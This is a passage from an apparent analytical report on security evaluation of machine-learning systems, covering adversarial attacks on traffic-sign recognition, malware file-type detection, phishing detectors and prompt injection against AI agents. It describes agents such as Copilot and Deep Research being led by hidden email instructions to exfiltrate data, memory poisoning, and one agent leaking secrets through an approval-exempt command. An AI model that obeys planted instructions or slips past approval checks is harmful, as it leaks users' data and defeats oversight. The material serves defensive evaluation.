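Xu and colleagues also reported that poisoning the detector's training data did not work well unless the attacker had unrealistic powers, such as the ability to inject more than 10,000 accesses. A security evaluation for the hospital would start from this result and test what a nurse could achieve with only the knowledge that nurses have.

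### Are attacks judged too leniently?

Eykholt and colleagues chose the hospital paper as a typical case. They cite Eykholt's own earlier work on road signs among the other attacks that assume very privileged access. Their complaint fits a survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which found that research often assumes attackers have more access than is realistic.

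They argue that reviewers apply a double standard. A new defence has to protect an isolated model against every existing attack and any future one a reviewer can imagine, while researchers proposing a new attack can assume they have the access it needs. As evidence, they count 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers among the evasion papers that two major security conferences accepted in 2023. They also describe two defences that a machine-learning conference rejected in 2020. In one case, a reviewer asked for tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the defence being tested. The researchers replied that they had run such tests, asked how to design a better one, and got no answer.

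This evidence is thin. Without the number of submissions, 21 to 4 could mean that researchers wrote more attack papers, or that few of the defences worked. Two rejections prove little, and Eykholt and colleagues do not say whether either defence was any good. Some asymmetry is also justified, because a defence paper makes a claim about every attack and an attack paper makes a claim about only one. They reject this argument because "every attack" is an impossible standard until somebody specifies a realistic attacker. How strong that attacker should be is also disputed. But Eykholt and colleagues are right that a reviewer can demand more tests of a defence and still ask, when reviewing an attack paper, how a nurse would get 24,000 log entries.

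Their experiment shows that testing a model in isolation can miss the protection provided by the rest of the system. They ran two standard evasion attacks on an image classifier, one white-box and one black-box, 100 times each. Every run succeeded, even after the team had trained the classifier to resist such attacks. They then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm at near-duplicates, which these attacks produce in large numbers. With the monitor in place, the white-box attack succeeded before the alarm in 7 of 100 runs, and the black-box attack in 13. The monitor raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands.

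An attacker who mixed in enough innocent queries to exceed the monitor's memory almost always succeeded again, but this took more queries and the attacker had to guess how long the memory was. This kind of defence would fail most reviewers' tests, but a system's owner might still value the delay.

### The case for attack research

Evaluators mostly look for kinds of failure that somebody has already found, and attack researchers find many of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe two that few testers would have thought to look for, and that a tester who measured only the model's errors would have missed. Xiao and colleagues altered images so that the system's resizing software turned them into pictures of something else. The model labelled the resized pictures correctly, but the system as a whole was still wrong. Nassi and colleagues got real self-driving cars to stop for a "phantom", a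 figure of a person with no depth. The cars' software worked as its developers intended, because they had designed it to prioritize anything shaped like a human.

Attack research can also give system owners time to respond before criminals use an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of researchers, lawyers, companies and officials. The participants thought that attacks on modern AI had so far occurred mostly in research settings and would become more frequent. They also noted that fixing a flaw in a model can require expensive retraining and may not be possible. If a fix would take a long time, the absence of criminal use so far is a weak reason to ignore a paper.

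A successful attack also sets a lower bound on risk. If p(*a*) is the chance that attack *a* succeeds, then for any attack *a*\* that a researcher demonstrates,

p(*a*\*) ≤ the highest p(*a*) of any attack in A.

If the demonstrated attack gets the contract 12% of the time, the best attack available to the same attacker does so at least 12% of the time. Failed attacks set no corresponding upper bound, so an evaluator who finds no successful attack can conclude almost nothing as firm. The lower bound applies to an attacker who tries and has the assumed access, so the owner cannot infer a year's expected loss from it.

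Attack papers are most useful for refuting false claims of safety. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker, so standard attacks fail and the model appears robust, although inputs that fool it still exist. The paper introduced techniques for finding such inputs and circumvented seven of the nine defences. Attacks had failed in the defences' original tests, and people had taken those failures as evidence of protection. One working attack was enough to refute each claim, even if no criminal would have bothered to use it.

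Practitioners and researchers often misunderstand each other about what an attack paper is meant to show. When Berlin questioned why Sophos should prioritize adversarial examples, Battista Biggio, one of the researchers behind the spam experiment, replied that his group had wanted to show that some ways of building detectors were much less secure than others. They had never expected to bypass a real antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that research may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge.

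### Attacks in ordinary words

Much of what was true in 2023 still holds for older kinds of AI. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. But whether attackers use gradients may matter less than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy using random trial and error instead of the gradient.

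Language models have brought a bigger change. An attacker who wants to hijack an agent can write the instruction in ordinary words and needs no copy of the model. Researchers can now publish the same easy method that suits a criminal, and they can test it on the product itself.

Two cases from 2025 closely resemble the email assistant. In EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Security sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's documents. Copilot followed instructions in the email, retrieved other data and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack required no action by the user. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made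 ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to a Gmail account, find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address.

The companies fixed both flaws. Microsoft knew of no customer attacked through EchoLeak, and ShadowLeak was a researchers' demonstration with no publicly known victims. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) has "real-world" in its subtitle, which is accurate for the product but could lead a reader to think that real customers were attacked. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, and a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen it.

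More cases followed in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one method was to poison an agent's memory. In August, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) described a flaw in Amazon's coding agent. Content planted in a workspace could make the agent leak sensitive data once the user opened the workspace and sent a message.

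An owner learns much more from these results than from an attack on a laboratory model, because the researchers got past whatever defences the product had at the time. Still, each result shows only that one route existed to one kind of data in one version of a product, and closing that route leaves the rest of A untested. Constantin attributes all four July attacks to the same underlying flaw, which is a reason to expect that closing one route will leave others open.

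Evidence of use outside research is also appearing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for hijacking agents. In December, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud business had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, and the company says it will stop. An evaluator who planned only for fraudsters would not have tested the email assistant against a cloud provider trying to protect itself.

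## Breaking the model versus compromising the system

Suppose a hidden instruction gets the email assistant's language model to output a request to send a reply with the contract attached. The attack has succeeded at the model level, because the attacker has made the model err. It succeeds at the system level only if the contract reaches the attacker, which requires the request to pass the permission check, the outgoing filter and the user's confirmation.

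*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a model error can be irrelevant in one context and critical in another. An attack's success rate against the model can therefore overstate or understate the risk to the system, depending on how the other components handle the model's errors.

### One attack, stage by stage

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to attack a simulated email assistant, and its results show how many attacks failed at each stage. In the main phase, contestants sent 370,724 messages, each meant to make the assistant send an email its user had not asked for. To succeed, a message had to be retrieved for the user's request, evade any detector, and get the model to call the sending tool with the right address and content. The organisers recorded the model's behaviour even when a detector had flagged the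 message.

| Outcome | Messages no detector flagged | Messages a detector flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software retrieved the message | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The model did exactly what the attacker wanted for about 24,400 of the 363,000 retrieved messages (6.7%). Only 3,000 of those (0.8% of retrieved messages) also escaped detection, so the attack success rate was about eight times higher at the model level than at the system level.

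An evaluator could not have worked out the system-level rate by testing the parts separately and multiplying the results. About half of the retrieved messages escaped detection, which suggests a combined rate of 6.7% × 50% ≈ 3.3%, four times the actual rate of 0.8%. The messages that worked best on the model were also easier to detect. The model called the tool for 19% of the flagged messages but only 4% of the others. Some of this difference may come from pooling results across two models and several kinds of defence. The assistant is not safe even at a rate of 0.8%, because contestants could try as often as they liked. On the level that required stealing a figure from another email, one team in six eventually beat all the stronger model's defences at once.

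The contest assistant had no filter on outgoing mail. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that filtering the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks, while a combination of defences that relied on the model itself let some through. An output filter acts after the model has failed, so a test that ended at the model would have missed the most effective defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the whole agent should be designed with the model as an untrusted component. It doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if other software blocks it before execution.

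That paper's eleven case studies also show how the parts around a model can make an attack worse. In one, a malicious web page or document could plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. A tester who counted this as one success in one attempt would understate the harm, because a single error kept causing leaks.

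Human review can fail without the reviewer making a mistake. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. A hidden instruction in a code file could get the agent to leak secrets through that command without asking the user. The paper adds that users may also approve a request they don't understand.

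Some attacks get past every check but still fail because the agent carries out the final action incorrectly. *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) found that attacks on web-browsing agents partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often struggled to complete the attacker's goal. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". It is poor protection because a more capable agent would complete the attack, and agents have become much more capable since that test. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same test but counts an attack as successful once it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal goes unmet. This cautious measure is sensible for a product whose model the developer will soon replace with a better one.

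### Stickers on road signs

At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US offer traffic-sign recognition, in which a camera behind the windscreen reads road signs for the driver. Researchers have shown since 2017 that printed stickers and posters can fool models built for this task. A hiding attack stops a model from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found six papers that had demonstrated such attacks with physical objects. Only two of them had tested commercial cars, and each had tested just one model of car.

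Results from one car can depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different limit, and about 40% of the printed signs worked. But the team had started with about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television in front of a camera, kept about 100 that reliably fooled a second model, and hand-picked which of those to print, so the 40% is a success rate for their best designs. They also counted an attack as a failure if the car showed no sign at all, although an attacker trying to hide a sign would count that as a success.

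Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different top-15 brand. They tested hiding attacks on two signs, the STOP sign and the 25 mph speed limit. One car read both signs and the other three read only one each, which gave five functions to attack. The team recreated three published attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE. Because carmakers keep their models secret, the researchers designed each attack against two publicly available models and tested whether it also worked on the cars. This made

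3 attacks × 2 public models × 5 functions = 30 combinations.

The researchers set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past each one three times at 5 mph. They counted an attack as failed if the dashboard showed the sign when the driver needed it, regardless of what the model had output in individual video frames. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

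| Attack | Success against other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both made the same car miss a STOP sign, although it still read altered speed-limit signs correctly. The laboratory figures were misleading in both directions. FTE had the best laboratory record and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it had no effect in these tests. RP2 had the worst laboratory record, yet one version of it made a popular car miss the STOP sign every time. The overall success rate of 6.67% therefore understates the risk to owners of that car.

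The two overall figures measure slightly different things. The 51.6% is the attacks' average success rate against other laboratory models, while the 6.67% is the share of attempts that worked on cars. Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, so three failures don't prove that a car resists a particular attack. The 84 failures across 28 combinations are much stronger evidence that these attacks don't work on cars in general.

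Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with this feature sold in the US in 2023. The estimate seems generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five possible brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four.

### Why one glimpse of a sign can be enough

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars store a detected sign and its location until they have passed it, however long that takes, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

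The feature makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Because a single detection is enough for the car to store and display a sign, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose a car has *m* such moments as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *x*. If the moments are independent of each other, then

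chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With ten moments and a 90% chance of success at each, hiding works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The false sign fails to appear only if all ten attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign, ten moments | Making a sign appear, ten moments |
| --- | --- | --- |
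| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

Independence may be a poor assumption for a printed sticker, since the sticker, the light and the camera stay much the same throughout the approach. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, hiding would work 90% of the time in this example instead of 35%. In the road tests, every combination worked in either all three runs or none. This could mean that the outcomes at different moments depend strongly on one another, or that the chance of success at each moment was close to 0% or 100%.

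The metrics that Wang and colleagues propose extend this calculation to attacks whose success varies with distance. They divide the approach into *n* stretches of road and measure the share of video frames in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₙ. The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where *d* is the distance at which the model first detects a normal sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. Then

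SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n) for appearing attacks.

The exponent spreads the *m* moments evenly over the *n* stretches. Earlier papers usually averaged over the frames instead. If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, the average is 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

The researchers then rescored the older attacks, using printed signs and laboratory models. With white-box access, RP2 hid a STOP sign in 56.8% of frames but in only an estimated 6.6% of approaches. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. RP2 worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so a car would have detected the sign as it came closer.

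The new metrics also changed which attacks looked strongest. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version, and with white-box access the hiding version's success rate per frame was about three times as high. Under the new metrics, the appearing version scored 87.6% and the hiding version 45.1%. One published refinement had improved an appearing attack's success per frame by 22%, but it raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because one detection was already enough for the attack to succeed.

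Memory probably explains only part of the road results. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its STOP-sign function, and the car that missed the STOP signs had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential factor, and could not look inside the cars to find others. The low test speed may also have helped the cars that store signs. Driving 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so these cars had far more chances to detect a sign than they would on a normal road.

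### A file sent to the wrong scanner

In three of the four cars, one correct detection could make up for many errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found the opposite in Gmail's malware checks, where an error by one component could stop a much stronger one from detecting malware.

Advanced malware scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail checks attachments in steps. A fast scan first looks for obvious signs of known malware. Then a model called Magika, together with some older tools, identifies the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is harmful, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

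The researchers, most of them at Google, attacked Magika, not the scanners. They had white-box access because Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used. They made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats by changing just 13 bytes in each, and the files remained valid.

The 90% figure applies only to the model. Gmail also uses file names to decide where to send attachments, and its older tools might still identify the file correctly, so fooling Magika was not always enough. To test the whole pipeline, the researchers prepared a malicious PDF that could also get past these other checks, and it reached a second account they controlled. They had picked a sample that popular antivirus scanners did not detect and removed its file extension, which would stop some recipients' computers from opening it. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success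 rate for the whole pipeline.

The risk came from how Gmail used Magika's output, so testing the components separately could easily have missed it. A tester who gave malicious PDFs to the PDF scanner might have found that it worked very well. Another might have noticed that Magika sometimes confused file types and reported a minor accuracy problem.

Google has since changed the system. The researchers first tried to make Gmail's private version of Magika different from the public one, by retraining it, altering its design or changing which bytes it reads. Attackers could get around these defences by training more models and looking for file changes that fooled all of them. Training Magika on attacked files made it more robust to small changes, but the strongest version reduced its accuracy on normal files from 99% to below 90%.

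Google deployed a defence that scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method and a secret key. An attacker can still study the public model, but can no longer rely on it to predict how the private one behaves. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled Magika only 20% of the time. Someone who obtained the key, or who could test a very large number of files on Gmail, might still succeed. The researchers accepted this because they aimed to make an attack difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the pipeline.

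### Fooling the detector and fooling the victim

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether pages that fool a detector also fool people. They trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones, and altered phishing pages in four ways until the pages got past it. They also used real phishing pages, collected by Apruzzese and colleagues, that a commercial detector had difficulty classifying.

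Each of the 470 participants judged screenshots of 15 pages that imitated or belonged to well-known brands. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half saw the evasive pages instead.

| Type of phishing page | Participants who recognised it as phishing |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered with images at the foot of the page, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
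| Altered with typing errors | 85% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory alterations evaded the detector without making people noticeably more suspicious. The fourth, typing errors, led most participants to recognise the page as phishing. People also recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. The alterations may not be the reason, since the evasive pages came from different criminals and imitated only eight of the 15 brands.

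A page that people find suspicious can still be a good choice for the attacker. Its overall chance of success is

chance of passing the detector × chance of fooling the person.

An ordinary phishing page passes this detector 2% of the time and fools 49% of people, so it succeeds about 1% of the time. A page with typing errors that always passes the detector fools 15% of people, so it succeeds about 15 times as often. A page with a new background also always passes, and it fools 50%. These figures assume that no other defence intervenes, but they show why an evaluator needs both measurements. An evaluator who tested only the detector would rate the typing errors and the new background as equally dangerous, while testing only people would suggest that typing errors make phishing less effective.

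Participants missed about half of the ordinary phishing pages, even though the researchers had told them the study was about phishing. They did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited often. People who haven't been warned would probably do worse. The participants also saw only screenshots and had nothing to lose. Deciding whether to let an assistant send an email is a different task, but the result is a good reason for evaluators to test how well a confirmation step works before relying on it.

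### Lessons from a large product in 2020

Researchers have argued for testing whole systems since before agents were common. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on an evaluation of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and they had full access to the software and the models.

Researchers found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models had to process data they were never designed for, and their odd behaviour could help an attacker find a better input. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors. In Gmail's routing problem, described five years later, one model's mistake similarly undermined the components that depended on it.

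Other findings favoured the defenders. Even with complete knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so the team suggested that systems stop responding after several bad inputs. Physical attacks on video came close to the attacker's goal in some frames and failed in others, and the researchers suggested treating this inconsistency as a possible indication of an attack. In a car that stores the first sign it detects, the inconsistency would make it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to make the car detect a false one.

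The team also found that models with known flaws sometimes stayed in use for long periods, because other software depended so closely on their outputs that engineers had to run old and new versions side by side. The team found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and put defences around it that engineers could update quickly. The paper names no product and gives no success rates, so these are lessons from experience rather than measurements. They are still valuable because few outsiders get this kind of access.

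### When testing one component is informative

Whole-system tests are slow and often hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each sign, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the lighting would change. They still can't explain why one car missed the STOP signs. With a laboratory model, researchers can run thousands of trials, change one thing at a time and inspect the model's internals. Wang and colleagues still use model-level metrics, since their own formulas need frame-by-frame measurements from a model as input.

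A component test can also set an upper limit on risk. If an attack can cause harm only by making the model err, it can't succeed against the system more often than against the model. For example, if the email assistant's model obeys hidden instructions in 2% of a certain kind of message, an attacker can steal a contract that way with at most 2% of those messages. This limit doesn't cover other routes, such as a stolen login, and it holds only if both rates use the same unit. An appearing attack that works at 10% of moments works at least once in 65% of approaches with ten independent moments, so the rate per moment is not an upper limit on the rate per approach.

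Component results matter most when the system has few safeguards outside the model, or when those safeguards may change. If earlier tests of the email assistant recorded only that no contract was stolen, nobody would know how much that outcome had depended on a confirmation step that the developer now wants to remove.

An evaluator can avoid this by recording the outcome of every stage, as the organisers of the email contest did. Suppose the model requests the forbidden email in 40 of 100 attacks, the permission check and the outgoing filter let all 40 through, and the user refuses every one. The system-level success rate is zero, but the owner learns that the contract's safety depends entirely on the user.

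## Which threat models an evaluation needs

A deployed system has more possible attackers than any team can imitate. Testers can more easily choose which to imitate if they start from the system rather than from a catalogue of attacks.

### From a deployment to a list of attackers

Testers first list the assets. For the email assistant, these include the contents of the mailbox, the power to send messages in the user's name, and the developer's computing budget. They then list the entry points, the places where somebody else's data gets in. These include incoming messages and attachments, software updates, and the "not spam" marks that the phishing filter learns from.

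The threat model next lists the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a component with more authority. A stranger's message crosses one when the software adds it to the model's input. The model's request to send a reply crosses another when the software acts on it.

That second boundary is easy to overlook because both sides belong to the owner. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, recommends treating the language model as a potential attacker. This makes sense even if the model has no bad intentions, because anyone who can get text into it may be able to influence its output. Every asset within the model's reach is therefore exposed to everyone who can write to it. Suppose a bank's model can read several customers' accounts to compare financial records, while the bank's website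 shows customers only their own. A customer could then get someone else's records by having the model fetch them, without breaking into the website.

For each entry point, testers then identify who can reach it and write down each attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and tolerance for being noticed, which often determines how many attempts the attacker can make. Three invented but ordinary deployments show how much these threat models differ.

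| | Shop's public chatbot | Bank's internal fraud detector | Email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main assets | Refunds it can grant, computing budget, the shop's reputation | Customers' money | The contract, the power to send mail |
| Entry points | Chat box, product reviews it reads | Payments, fraud reports used in retraining | Incoming mail, attachments, user's requests |
| Typical attackers | Anonymous user, author of a fake review | Card thief, employee who knows the rules | Stranger who sends a message |
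| What the attacker sees | Every answer | Whether a payment went through | Usually nothing, unless the attack works |
| Possible attempts | Thousands | A few per stolen card | A few before the user grows suspicious |
| Cost of being noticed | A new account | The card, or the employee's job | This target, though others remain |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries is a realistic threat to the chatbot. It is not realistic against the fraud detector, because a card thief would run out of cards, or against the email assistant, because a stranger who writes to it gets no answers to learn from. Jailbreaks matter a good deal for the chatbot, but the email assistant's user gains little by tricking it into revealing a mailbox they can already read. If the fraud detector contains no language model, nobody can hijack it with hidden instructions.

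If two attackers have the same goal and one can do everything the other can, testers can start with the stronger attacker and test the weaker one only if the stronger one succeeds. Testers decide separately how much effort to allow the strongest attacker.

### What 271 practitioners reported

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* examines how often outsiders have the access that attack papers assume. Kathrin Grosse and three colleagues listed what each of the six most studied attacks requires, such as the ability to change training data or to see a model's outputs. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether outsiders had that access to one of their projects.

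The most common arrangement, which 32.8% of participants reported, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Only 1.8% gave access to everything. The six attacks, with evasion split by the attacker's knowledge, therefore apply to very different shares of the sample.

| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Participants who reported such access |
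| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Model's internals and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the internals | 34.6% |
| Model stealing, membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 35–37% |
| Attribute inference (learning general properties of the training data) | Model's parameters | 4.8% |

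This is why Grosse and colleagues concluded that every threat model applies somewhere, but that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favor. An evaluator cannot rule out any of the six threat models in advance, but should expect most of them to be irrelevant to any particular system.

The figure for poisoning is probably too low. An attacker who cannot alter a company's training data directly may still be able to alter a public source from which the company collects it. Grosse and colleagues estimate that, if public data is counted, an attack that requires altering 5% of the training data could affect 40.6% of the sample. That assumes the attacker can alter all the public data and that no quality check removes the changes. Most poisoning papers assume the attacker can alter more than 5%, and 13 of the 16 in one earlier survey altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Of the participants,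 48.1% also build on third-party models, so an attacker might plant a backdoor in one of those instead.

Practitioners also reported how many queries an outsider could send. Of these participants, 36.5% said none, about 15.5% said fewer than 100, 4.8% said between 100 and 1,000, 7.4% said between 1,000 and 100,000, 1.1% said more than 100,000, and about 15.5% said there was no limit. The rest did not answer. However, the attacks in eight of 11 black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that only 4.8% of participants reported.

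The mismatch is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a query limit is a ceiling. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Adding up the higher categories gives

7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6% ≈ 24%

of participants whose systems would allow it. An attack that needed only a handful of queries could reach up to 44%. Attackers with small budgets are therefore worth testing, since they can reach nearly twice as many systems.

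The survey is a limited guide to threat models. Participants could report only the access they knew about, and the percentages cover access by outsiders, not employees. The survey excluded people who said they only used products such as ChatGPT, and it was conducted before agents were common. Participants who knew more about AI security did not report noticeably different access, so owners may have restricted access for reasons unrelated to attacks. Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on settings that are easy to change. If the shop's chatbot resists an attack only because customers can send just 50 messages a day, the marketing department could unknowingly remove that protection by raising the limit.

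### When a robust model is worth the cost

Even a realistic attack may not justify training a model to resist it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for a "robust" model, one that attackers cannot easily fool. Training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

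They compare the cost of errors in the two models. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attacked input costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. The robust model makes errors on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The average cost per prediction is then

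normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling the terms they share leaves

cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

The left side is the saving from the attacks that no longer succeed, and the right side is the cost of the extra errors. The largest accuracy loss worth accepting is therefore

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. This matches the paper's example. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, z rises to about 48 points, and a robust model could be wrong more than half the time and still do no more harm overall than the original.

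| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.9 | 8.6 | 48 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 | 48 | 86 |

*Largest accuracy loss worth accepting, in percentage points, for a model that is 95% accurate.*

The equation alone does not support a general recommendation against robust models. When attacks are rare, the choice depends almost entirely on their frequency multiplied by how much more they cost than ordinary errors, and owners are often unsure of both. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a borrower who received a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad.

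Accuracy losses can also be large in practice. Robust training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model by more than nine percentage points. For a model that starts at 99% accuracy, a nine-point loss breaks even if one file in 10,000 is an attack and each successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

Training costs raise the bar further. Suppose every error costs $10, attacks make up 1% of inputs and robustness costs half a point of accuracy. The robust model then saves

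$10 × (0.0095 − 0.005) = $0.045

per prediction. If it costs an extra $100,000 to train, it pays for itself after about 2.2 million predictions. A large bank might make that many in a day, but a small insurer might never do so before the model needs replacing.

The case for most firms therefore depends on p being very small. Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge for an average company. They consider only black-box and gray-box evasion realistic threats for which a robust model would be an important defence. They call all white-box attacks impractical and other poisoning attacks unrealistic, and say that existing privacy techniques can handle most attempts to extract data. They based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. The low rating for white-box attacks is doubtful where a company uses a model that anyone can download, as Gmail did.

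Raff and colleagues' second argument is stronger: even where attacks are likely, changing the system around the model may be cheaper than making the model robust. Only one of their eight case studies has a reported financial loss. In that case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax office's facial-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key, which would have made a more robust face model much less important.

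They make exceptions for banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix easier weaknesses, so p can rise as an owner improves its other defences. An owner can check p by having experts review a random sample of predictions. If 3,000 reviews find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%, provided the reviewers would recognise an attack.

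A security evaluation can improve the calculation by replacing the assumption that every attack succeeds with a measured success rate. If attacks on the normal model succeed at a rate s, the A in the numerator becomes s − (1 − A). Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the acceptable loss in the 48-point example falls to about 14 points. That could change the decision, but only if the testers imitated the attackers the owner faces.

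### Four kinds of attacker an agent faces

The cost model suits a classifier, which makes many similar decisions. An agent can do serious damage with one action, and the damage depends largely on its permissions. Four threat models cover most of the ways someone could use those permissions to harm the owner or the user.

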